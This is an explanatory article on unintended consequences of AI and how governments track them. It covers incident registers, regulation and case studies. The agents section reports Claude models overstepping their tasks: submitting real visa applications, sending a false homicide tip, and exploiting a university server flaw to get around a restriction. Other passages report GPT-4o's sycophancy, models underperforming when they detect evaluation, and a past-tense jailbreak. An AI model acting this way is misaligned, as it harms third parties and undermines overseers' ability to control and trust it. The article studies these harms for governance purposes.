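# Unintended consequences of AI: how governments monitor them, and how guardrails, voluntary commitments and binding rules compare

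## What is an unintended consequence of AI, and why is it often found only after release?

An unintended consequence of artificial intelligence (AI) is an effect of an AI system that its makers and users were not trying to produce, whether or not they could have foreseen it. The effect can be welcome, but the term usually refers to harm. For example, a chatbot built to be pleasant agrees with a user's false beliefs, or software meant to speed up hiring rejects good applicants. An AI system usually has a developer, which makes it, and a deployer, which puts it to use in a product, a workplace or a public service. The person harmed is often neither of these, and may not know that an AI system was involved.

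Much of the current debate concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable of these models. Narrower systems, such as those that score loan applications or read medical scans, have unintended consequences too.

### Why planned action goes astray

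In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton published "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", an essay on why deliberate actions have results that people did not plan. He was most interested in organised action, because organisations tend to write down their purpose, so an observer can compare the result with the aim. AI suits this kind of study well because developers have to state part of a system's purpose as a mathematical target for training.

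Merton named five sources of unintended consequences. The first is ignorance, where people act on partial knowledge because the rest does not exist or would take too long to gather. For example, a developer who trains a speech recogniser on one region's accents cannot tell how well it will handle others. The second is error, where people misjudge something they could have known, often out of habit. A hospital might assume that a model that worked on last decade's patients will work on today's. The third is a pressing interest in the immediate result, which keeps people from thinking about later ones. A video service that wants more minutes watched this quarter may never ask how its recommendations affect viewers over a year.

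Basic values can also lead people to overlook consequences, even when they aren't greedy. A team that believes knowledge should be free may publish a powerful model for anyone to download and consider its later uses someone else's responsibility. Lastly, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. A navigation app that reports a clear side street may send enough drivers there to block it.

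Better testing helps mainly with ignorance and error. It does little about interests and values, because they determine what people test for. It also does little about the navigation app's mistake, which doesn't exist until drivers follow the app's advice.

### Unforeseen harm, accepted harm and misuse

Merton's title used "unanticipated", and later writers, including Merton himself, came to treat "unintended" as a synonym, but people can anticipate consequences they do not intend. Doctors who prescribe a drug do not intend its side effects, but they know about them and weigh them against the cure. AI developers are often in the same position. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that current techniques make fabricated answers and bad advice rarer, but not rare enough for many high-stakes settings.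 A company that releases a model knowing this has accepted some harm, mostly on other people's behalf. Bengio and colleagues also note that there is no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision about acceptable risk before release.

This is why some critics distrust the phrase "unintended consequences". *Unintended by Design*, an essay on how designers talk about technology, argues that people use it to dismiss ethical and political concerns. The complaint is fair when the harm was foreseen, because intent is then not the issue, but it is weaker when the harm was a surprise. After a surprise, investigators need to find out which test would have caught the problem, whereas after a harm that was foreseen and accepted, they need to find out who accepted it and whether the people affected had any say.

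Deliberate misuse is separate from unintended consequences because the user gets the effect they intended, as when a fraudster clones a voice to empty a bank account. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which they define as risks that come from widespread use across society. Unintended consequences fall mainly under the last two. Systemic risks can arise even if no single use goes wrong. For example, office workers each save a minute when they accept a plausible suggestion without checking it, but an organisation full of such workers may end up with nobody able to spot a bad one. The line between misuse and unintended consequences is still blurred, since the developer of the voice software did not intend the fraud either. In practice, misuse differs because a fraudster looks for a way around each new safeguard.

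### Why tests before release miss harm

Developers test their models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score, and hire "red teams" to attack a model and look for weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how a model performs on such tests and what it does in the world.

Part of the gap between test results and real use comes from the tests themselves. Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer with a shortcut that would be useless in real work. Even a sound test measures behaviour only under test conditions. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues report, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark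 scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have missed the problem. A second study followed models through more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting and found unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark results. The second study is stronger evidence because it concerns actual use, though it covers only one field.

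Testing before release can miss failures that are rare per question but numerous once many people use a model. If a model fails with probability *p* on each question, the chance that it passes *n* independent test questions without a single failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So a developer who runs 10,000 questions and sees no failure can say, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. If each asked one question a week, a failure rate just under that limit would mean about 210,000 failures a week, even though the model had passed every test question. The calculation also overstates how much the test shows, because it assumes that real users ask the same sorts of questions as the testers did.

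Exposure is how much people use an AI system. A count of failures means little without it, because a widely used system with a low failure rate can produce more failures than a dangerous one that few people use.

Real users make requests that testers do not. Researchers have bypassed a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense, a trick that is obvious only after someone has tried it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives two more reasons why failures appear only in use: people find purposes for a system that nobody planned, and models behave in ways that nobody predicted. Even after release, some failures take time to find. A study of cloud services for generative AI, cited in the same paper, found that people rather than automated monitors had reported 38.3% of the incidents.

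A newer difficulty is that models may recognise when they are being tested, which would make the results a less reliable guide to their behaviour after release. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and that in experiments some have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere.

Companies also have a financial incentive to release early, because one that delays for further tests may lose customers to a less careful rival. Much of the harm from an early release falls on people who are not the company's customers. Market competition thus strengthens the immediate interest that Merton described.

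### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that harms discovered late are usually hard to repair. In the central passage, quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), he says that a technology can be controlled early on, but too little is known about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Firms have invested in the technology by then, people have arranged their lives around it, and those who profit from it will defend it.

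Collingridge expected mistakes, so his remedies are meant to keep decisions correctable. According to Genus and Stirling, they include keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialised infrastructure.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that compares several decades of cases, treats the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control, and finds it less binding than its starkest form suggests. Nobody could fully analyse how an airliner or a nuclear plant might fail. But these systems were few or built to standard designs, competent organisations ran them, and engineers could add many layers of backup, so strong control made up for the limited knowledge. The article finds more trouble with general capabilities whose risks depend on how people use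 them, and with loosely bounded technologies that share one name. It puts AI in the second group.

AI has features of both. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few companies can do it, somewhat as in aviation. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also change or withdraw it overnight, which no carmaker could do with cars already sold. But developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall them afterwards. How hard it will be to control a model later therefore depends a good deal on whether its developer publishes the weights at release.

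AI policy has its own version of Collingridge's problem, called the "evidence dilemma". The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the term for policymakers' need to weigh the benefits and risks of coming advances without much scientific evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, now describes the dilemma as a choice between responding prematurely, which may entrench ineffective policies, and responding late, which may leave society exposed to serious risks. In 1980, Collingridge worried that the technology would become entrenched, and the newer dilemma adds that a bad rule can become entrenched too. It also takes into account how quickly AI changes, since evidence about one model may become available when most people are already using its successor.

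Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that policymakers should draw on simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries, as well as on harm already observed. They also favour policies that generate evidence, such as duties to publish safety information and systems for reporting harm after release. Such policies look like the most defensible early step because they are useful however the facts turn out. But a duty to disclose does not by itself prevent harm, and if a harm is both fast and irreversible, the information comes too late.

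### Incidents, near misses and guardrails

To learn from harm, people have to agree on what to record. An incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use led to actual harm, or to a breach that a given law or guideline counts as one. The most widely borrowed definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an incident there as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

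- injury or harm to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes harm from misuse, whether deliberate or accidental. A register built on that definition will therefore contain frauds as well as accidents, and anyone studying unintended harm has to separate them first.

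A near miss is an event that could readily have become an incident but did not. Perset and Aranda class near misses as "hazards", while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, counts them as incidents. Two registers can therefore have different incident counts for the same year without either being wrong. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether one faulty model that harms people in a thousand separate deployments is one incident or a thousand, and nobody has settled this. Slow harms are the hardest to classify as incidents, because something like a gradual loss of skill across a profession has no date on which it happened. Legal definitions, which decide what a company must report, are mostly narrower than any of these.

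A guardrail is any measure that limits what an AI system can do or how people may use it. Engineers often use the word only for something inside the product, such as a filter that blocks certain requests. Policymakers also use it for measures outside the product, such as a company's internal rule that a second team must approve a release, or a law that forbids a particular use.

### From self-regulation to binding rules

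Guardrails differ in who writes them and what happens when someone ignores them. Self-regulation, at one end of the range, lets companies set their own rules and judge their own compliance. They usually do this through voluntary commitments, which are public promises that carry no legal penalty of their own if broken. Frontier developers often put these promises in a safety framework, a published document that lists the severe risks the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

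Binding rules, at the other end, are legal duties that a regulator or court can enforce. Some specify the measure a company must take, while others specify only the result. Co-regulation falls in between, with industry writing or applying detailed standards that the law backs.

The argument for leaving companies a large role is that they know what data went into a model, what went wrong in training and how it did on internal tests. Outsiders mostly do not, so a regulator working alone may well regulate the wrong thing. But the company that decides how much risk is acceptable also gains from an early release, which is a reason not to leave everything to companies. Co-regulation tries to use their knowledge without relying on their incentives, so it needs independent verification, in which someone the company does not control checks its safety claims.

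California's frontier AI law, SB 53, attempts this. It follows what Singer, Bateman and colleagues call a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies have the power to check their claims. The law requires companies to disclose but lets them choose much of what they disclose.

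## How do well-meant AI systems come to do harm?

Five mechanisms account for many of the known cases in which AI systems built for good purposes do harm. A developer may train a system on a measure that misses the real goal, or on users' approval. People may use the system for something its designers never planned, an AI agent may go beyond its task, and an organisation may slowly lose skills after it adopts AI. The mechanism largely determines who can notice the problem and who can fix it. Mechanisms can also combine. For example, a chatbot that tends to agree with people is more dangerous when someone in crisis confides in it.

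### A measure that misses the real goal

Developers train many AI systems to predict something. If the outcome they care about is hard to measure, they choose a proxy, meaning a quantity that is easier to measure and usually rises and falls with that outcome. Problems start when the proxy does not rise and fall with the outcome for some people.

The best-known example comes from American healthcare, where hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and help coordinating appointments. Places are limited, so many health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need the help most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product at a large teaching hospital. By industry estimates, health systems were applying tools of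 this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the cost of their care the next. The hospital ranked patients by predicted cost. Those above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those between the 55th and 97th. Cost looked like a sensible proxy for medical need because sick people need more care, and every insured patient has bills. The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients.

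But American healthcare spent about $1,800 a year less, on average, on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The researchers point to barriers such as transport and time off work, and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients. To see how this distorts the ranking, suppose that spending on a patient is *C* = *kN*, where *N* is how much care the patient needs and *k* is the spending per unit of need. If *k* is 20% lower for one group, a patient from that group has to need 25% more care to get the same score.

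The actual gap was close to this. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 for White patients. The researchers estimated that Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, and would have made up 46.5% if equally sick patients had had an equal chance of qualifying.

Outside academics found the problem, and only because they could compare the hospital's scores with its medical records. Patients could not notice it, since someone who never receives an invitation doesn't know that a score ruled them out. The records covered 2013 to 2015 and the study appeared in October 2019, so the problem went unreported for at least four years.

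The correction was fairly simple. The researchers trained new models on the same data to predict different things. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data from about 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than White patients. Predicting a mixture of health and cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

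In Merton's terms, this was more error than ignorance, because the hospital's own records contained the information needed to find the problem. The new target, a count of diagnosed conditions, is still a proxy. It can also understate how ill people are if they rarely see a doctor, because they have fewer diagnoses on file.

### Training on users' approval

After a chatbot has learned from text, its developer usually trains it further with a reward, a score for each answer, to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some of the reward may come from what users say they like, which is a proxy for what helps them.

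In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people were then using in ChatGPT, to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Instead, the update made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

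One of the changes was an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward could favour flattery. Suppose that the total reward is *R* = *aM* + *bT*, where *M* is the main reward, *T* is the reward from the thumbs, and *a* and *b* are their weights. If a flattering answer loses one point on *M* but gains two on *T*, its total reward is higher whenever *b* is more than half of *a*, even if nobody has reduced the main reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

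The model scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The users' reaction was weak evidence, since their liking for the model was also part of the problem. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the evaluation scores and user feedback and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

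The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise from the model, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

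The explanation comes from OpenAI alone, and outsiders cannot rerun the training to see how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The withdrawal dealt with only one unusually visible case of flattery. Any developer that trains on ratings faces the same pressure, and a slightly flattering model is much harder to spot than one that praises everything. OpenAI also said it had not fully recognised how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

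### A use that nobody designed for

Many people use ChatGPT, a general assistant, to write emails or fix computer code, but some also tell it things they might otherwise tell a friend or a therapist. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

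ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even these small shares correspond to roughly 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. The figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since many of these people may have been in crisis before they opened it. Some may have found it helpful. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare.

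Harm can build up over a long exchange. A chatbot that is available all night may keep agreeing with someone whose beliefs are becoming less realistic. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short conversations and could weaken in long ones, so they may be weakest when a distressed person has been talking for hours and most needs them. The company consulted more than 170 mental health experts and said in October that, in its own evaluations, an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in mental health conversations.

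A mass shooting in Canada raised the question of how a company should handle what users tell its chatbot. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. According to CIVICUS LENS's *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), an interview with the AI policy researcher Caio Machado, the shooter had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT months earlier. OpenAI now faces 38 lawsuits in a US federal court, including one from the government of British Columbia, that accuse it of failing to warn the police.

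OpenAI says its systems flagged the account over these conversations months before the attack, and that staff reviewed the activity and banned the account without telling the police. The plaintiffs allege that some staff recommended alerting the Canadian police and that company leaders overruled them. OpenAI maintains that the activity did not meet its threshold for a police referral at the time. It also says it found a second account belonging to the shooter only after her name became public, despite having systems meant to catch people who return after a ban.

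The lawsuits therefore concern a decision more than a technical failure. OpenAI has since changed its criteria and says it would report the same activity today. It also says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Machado points out that we can't tell from this figure how many credible threats the company missed or how often it wrongly flagged someone.

Lowering the threshold for reporting users can also cause harm, because people write crime fiction and describe fears that they will never act on. If a detector wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 of 800 million weekly users, it would produce 8,000 false alarms a week. Human reviewers would have to sort through them, and each mistaken referral could send the police to an innocent person's door. Machado recommends a clear legal threshold for reporting, with trained threat assessors for ambiguous cases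 and redress for people the company wrongly flags.

The shooter intended the violence, so the shooting itself is not an unintended consequence of AI in the usual sense. But OpenAI did not plan to be in the position of deciding when to break a confidence. Therapists have professional training and rules for that decision, while OpenAI had a threshold it had written itself. Nobody can know for certain whether a better threshold would have prevented the deaths, because that depends on what the police would have done with a warning.

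### Agents that go beyond their task

An AI agent takes actions, such as opening web pages or filling in forms, as well as producing text. Its mistakes can therefore affect other people directly, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does harm only if someone acts on it.

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed several cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody had asked for. The cases occurred during evaluations and the company's internal use, not customer use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes their real-world impact as minimal.

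*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application form. The practice version failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications there. A State Department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), for *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, that one came in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the official said the model had not compromised any department systems.

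Anthropic found the incidents in late September and contacted the State Department on 8 October, more than four months after the first application. The incidents required no hacking because the department's form was open to the public, and the department had no reason to expect practice applications.

In the other case, Anthropic had asked a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, which had a form for tips. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to have seen someone matching the description nearby. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page did not contain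 a description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty and sent the form.

The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the homicide investigators. Nobody at the police department knew it came from an AI system until Anthropic told them. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say they were told on 7 October, while a note in Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. They called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their statement that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families". Both episodes were closer to near misses than to serious incidents, but the false tip was harmless partly because a spam filter happened to catch it.

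Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour it disclosed to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The visa applications fit this description, as does a case at a university that Bot Mutiny summarises from the company's report. A model could not reach an online tool it needed for a scientific analysis, so it looked for another way in. It found a script on the university's server that returned any file it asked for, and used it to copy the script's own code. The model then found a flaw in that code that let it run commands on the server.

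The police tip seems to have had a different cause. The model had not met an obstacle, and Anthropic thinks it was only producing example content. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. Whoever wrote them had not thought of a murder tip line. A longer list of forbidden actions will help with known cases, but an agent that visits random pages will eventually find one that the list does not cover.

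Anthropic has since made both kinds of change. It is modifying Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely, and it has built tools that blocked all of the described cases in its tests. It has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Cutting access is the more dependable measure because it works even if the model ignores or misreads its instructions. But it can only be temporary, because a web agent must eventually use the real web to be useful. In July, OpenAI's agents did more damage when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test.

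### Effects on the organisation

An AI system can work roughly as its developer promised and still cause harm because of how people adapt to it. The UK government met this problem when it built Assist, a writing and research tool for its communications staff that more than 200 public organisations now use. The Assist team described what it had learned in Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), which defines hidden risks as unintended consequences that go unnoticed until they become an obvious problem or a crisis.

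The toolkit illustrates these risks with fictional workplaces. In one, a manager called Sarah uses an AI tool to score job applications. Her employer requires her to check the scores but makes the training optional. The tool gives a plausible reason for each score, and Sarah assumes her employer would not have bought an unreliable product, so she accepts every score without asking for a second opinion. If every manager does the same, any bias in the tool will affect hiring across the organisation, even though a person reviewed each decision.

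Another invented employee, Marco, has his routine work automated so that he can concentrate on harder tasks. He later realises that the easy tasks had given him a rest, and he and his colleagues become tired and less productive. Their employer might respond by automating more, because nothing shows that the AI tool is the cause. Better training data or a stricter content filter would not help Marco.

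Government Communications warns that human review, the usual safeguard against an unreliable tool, fails when reviewers lack time, expertise or the authority to object. It cites research in which judges reviewed an algorithm's bail recommendations and 90% of their overrides added bias. Terms of use that make each user responsible for checking the output are an even weaker safeguard, since few people read them.

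The workplaces are made up, so they show how over-reliance could develop but not how often it does. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, measured the performance of real doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help them spot more polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. To see how the doctors performed when the tool was off, the researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

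Before the centres had AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The difference is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If lost skill explains all of it, doctors working without the tool would miss an adenoma in about 60 more patients per 1,000. Inexperience does not explain the drop, because all 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

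Other explanations are possible. The study was observational, and the centres were busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations in total compared with 795, and hurried doctors may miss more. Detection with the AI switched on was 25.3%, also below the original rate. If the tool helps and only the doctors' unaided skill had declined, one might expect a higher figure, so the patients or the workload may have changed too. The study is a good reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but it does not establish how much skill they lost.

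Doctors and patients were unlikely to notice such a decline, because an examination that misses a polyp looks the same as one that finds a healthy bowel. The drop appeared within three months of the tool's introduction, but the study came out in August 2025, more than three years later. A clinic could detect a decline much sooner by scheduling some examinations without AI and tracking the results, which would also keep its doctors in practice.

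### Who could have prevented the harm

In most of these cases, the system did well on the measure its makers were watching. The hospital software predicted costs accurately, users liked the new GPT-4o, and the visa agent got its form submitted. The harm was in something nobody was measuring at the time. Tumbler Ridge is the exception, because OpenAI's monitoring picked up the conversations and the dispute is about what its staff did next.

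How long it took to discover a harm depended mainly on whether the people affected could see that something was wrong, and had little to do with how serious the harm was. Millions of users could see GPT-4o's flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The patients whom the hospital software passed over could not tell that anything was wrong, and it took years for someone to compare the right records. The false police tip sat unnoticed in a spam folder, and only the company that had run the model could connect it to a test.

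The cases differ most in who had the power to prevent them. OpenAI alone could have stopped the GPT-4o update, and Anthropic both built and operated the agents that went wrong. Responsibility for the health algorithm was more widely shared. Its manufacturer chose the wrong target, but any hospital that bought it could have compared its scores with how ill patients were, as the researchers eventually did. The deployer is best placed to prevent over-reliance, because a software company cannot see how well doctors work without its product. People in crisis depend on several parties, including the chatbot's developer, health services and the police, and none of these sees the whole situation.

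A rule that applied only to developers would therefore do little to protect Sarah's job applicants or the Polish patients. A rule that applied only to deployers could not have prevented the GPT-4o update, because the businesses and individuals who used ChatGPT had no say in how OpenAI trained it.

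## What do existing records of AI incidents tell governments?

Governments can learn from existing records what kinds of harm AI systems have caused, but seldom how common a harm is or whether it is becoming more common. The two best-known public registers rely mainly on press reports. Laws that require frontier developers to report incidents are new and cover a narrow set of events. Reporting has been mandatory for longer for vehicles and medical devices, but it also has gaps.

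### How the two main registers work

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is almost entirely automated. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same story into "events". About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.

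The models then classify each article, and the event gets the most common label. For example, if two of the three articles about an "incident" describe only a possible harm, the event is relabelled as a hazard. Another model writes the title and summary, and checks whether the ten most similar existing entries describe the same event.

On 2 December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards, up from about 17,629 in mid-September, or roughly 24 new entries a day. Many entries describe no harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5,312 of the 14,530 entries listed in spring 2026 were hazards. Recent hazards include a forecast that AI will make asset prices collapse and a plan to put a data centre in orbit.

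Contributors to the AI Incident Database submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors group those about the same incident. Most contributors submit whatever they happen to read, though some search systematically. By spring 2026 the database held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Newer entries are numbered as high as 1783, according to the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page.

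### What the registers miss and what they count twice

Before a harm can appear in either register, someone has to detect it, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and pass it on. The register must then pick up the report and accept it as relevant. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the losses at these six steps compound. If, for illustration, half the cases that reached each step got through it, the register would contain one case in 64.

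The incidents that reach these records are not typical. A shocking answer from an American chatbot will very probably be recorded if it spreads on social media. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't be, because no single victim can afford to pursue the matter and no journalist writes about it. Open-weight models create another gap in the records. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), Matias and Zhang note that developers have trouble observing incidents when other people run their open-weight models.

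Events involving famous people are more likely to be recorded. The OECD's entries for 1 December 2026 include fake photos of two South Korean actors on a date and a fake picture of an Egyptian actress looking ill. The same event can also appear more than once. In early October, the OECD monitor had two entries about one fake video of the Indian actress Janhvi Kapoor and three about overlapping attacks on South Korean financial companies. One likely reason is that the software adds new articles to an entry for only four days, so later coverage may be recorded as a new event.

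Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for reports of American chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The AI Incident Database can mislead in the other direction. It had 12 matching entries for 2025, but the researchers used software to estimate that these included between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of the harms came from two entries about whole groups of users or chatbots, while most of the other entries concerned one person or one safety test.

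Editors' choices also affect the trend in recorded incidents. The AI Incident Database added 101 incidents from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 148 from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026). Some fake election videos had led Atherton, who edits the database's *AI Incident Roundup*, to work backwards through Kosovo's local press, and at least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo. The 2026 roundup warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Apparent falls can be just as misleading, and the database attributes its low intake in 2022 to limited data collection rather than a safer year.

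### Why a rising count need not mean rising danger

The number of recorded incidents, *N*, depends on how much people use a system (its exposure, *E*), how often a use causes harm (*h*), and what share of those harms somebody records (*r*):

*N* = *E* × *h* × *r*

In an invented example, a chatbot has 10 million conversations in its first year and a register records 100 incidents. In the second year, it has 50 million conversations and the register records 200 incidents. Recorded incidents doubled, but use grew fivefold, so the recorded rate fell from 10 to 4 incidents per million conversations.

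Even at the lower rate, twice as many incidents means that a health service has more people to help. The fall in the recorded rate also matches the fall in actual harm per conversation only if *r*, the share of harms on record, has stayed the same. If *r* had dropped to 40% of its earlier level because journalists lost interest, the chatbot would be as dangerous per conversation as before.

The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using a share corrects for the growth of news coverage, but coverage is a poor measure of how much AI is used. The share would fall if newspapers printed more stories about AI companies' stock prices, even if every AI system stayed the same.

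### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose that analysts estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and compare how fast each has grown. The analyst first defines who is at risk, what exposes them to the risk, which event counts as harm and over what period. The best evidence is an authoritative source that measures the quantity directly. If none exists, the analyst combines partial sources, then asks experts, and abandons the estimate if the top of the experts' plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom.

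The two trends place each harm in one of four categories:

- **Escalating:** harm per use is rising, and exposure is not falling.
- **Mitigating:** exposure is rising, but harm per use is not.
- **Concentrating:** exposure is falling, but harm per use is not.
- **Receding:** harm per use is falling, and exposure is not rising.

Anything too uncertain to place is "unclassifiable". The researchers tried the method on conversations in which Americans sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, whether or not the user then came to harm. They calculated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, using ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning.

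To estimate how often chatbots answered badly, the researchers used OpenAI's published tests. These suggested that about 60% of ChatGPT's answers in difficult conversations of this kind were undesirable until July 2025, about 20% in August and September, and about 8% from October. The researchers applied these shares to all chatbots and estimated that there were 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number rose by two thirds, while the harmful share of these conversations fell from 60% to 33%. They classed the harm as mitigating. After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, they gave that classification a probability of about 59%, compared with 32% for unclassifiable and 10% for escalating.

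This conclusion depends heavily on OpenAI's data. The number of harmful conversations is the number of sensitive ones multiplied by the share of OpenAI's answers that were bad. The falling rate is therefore just the improvement OpenAI measured in its own tests, applied to its competitors as well. The incident databases contributed very little. A government that wanted a firmer answer would need usage figures and failure rates from each company, and a way to check them.

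The method works less well for deliberate harm, because attackers do not report how often they try. The researchers could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, which use AI to fake a real person's face or voice.

### Sorting harms into phases

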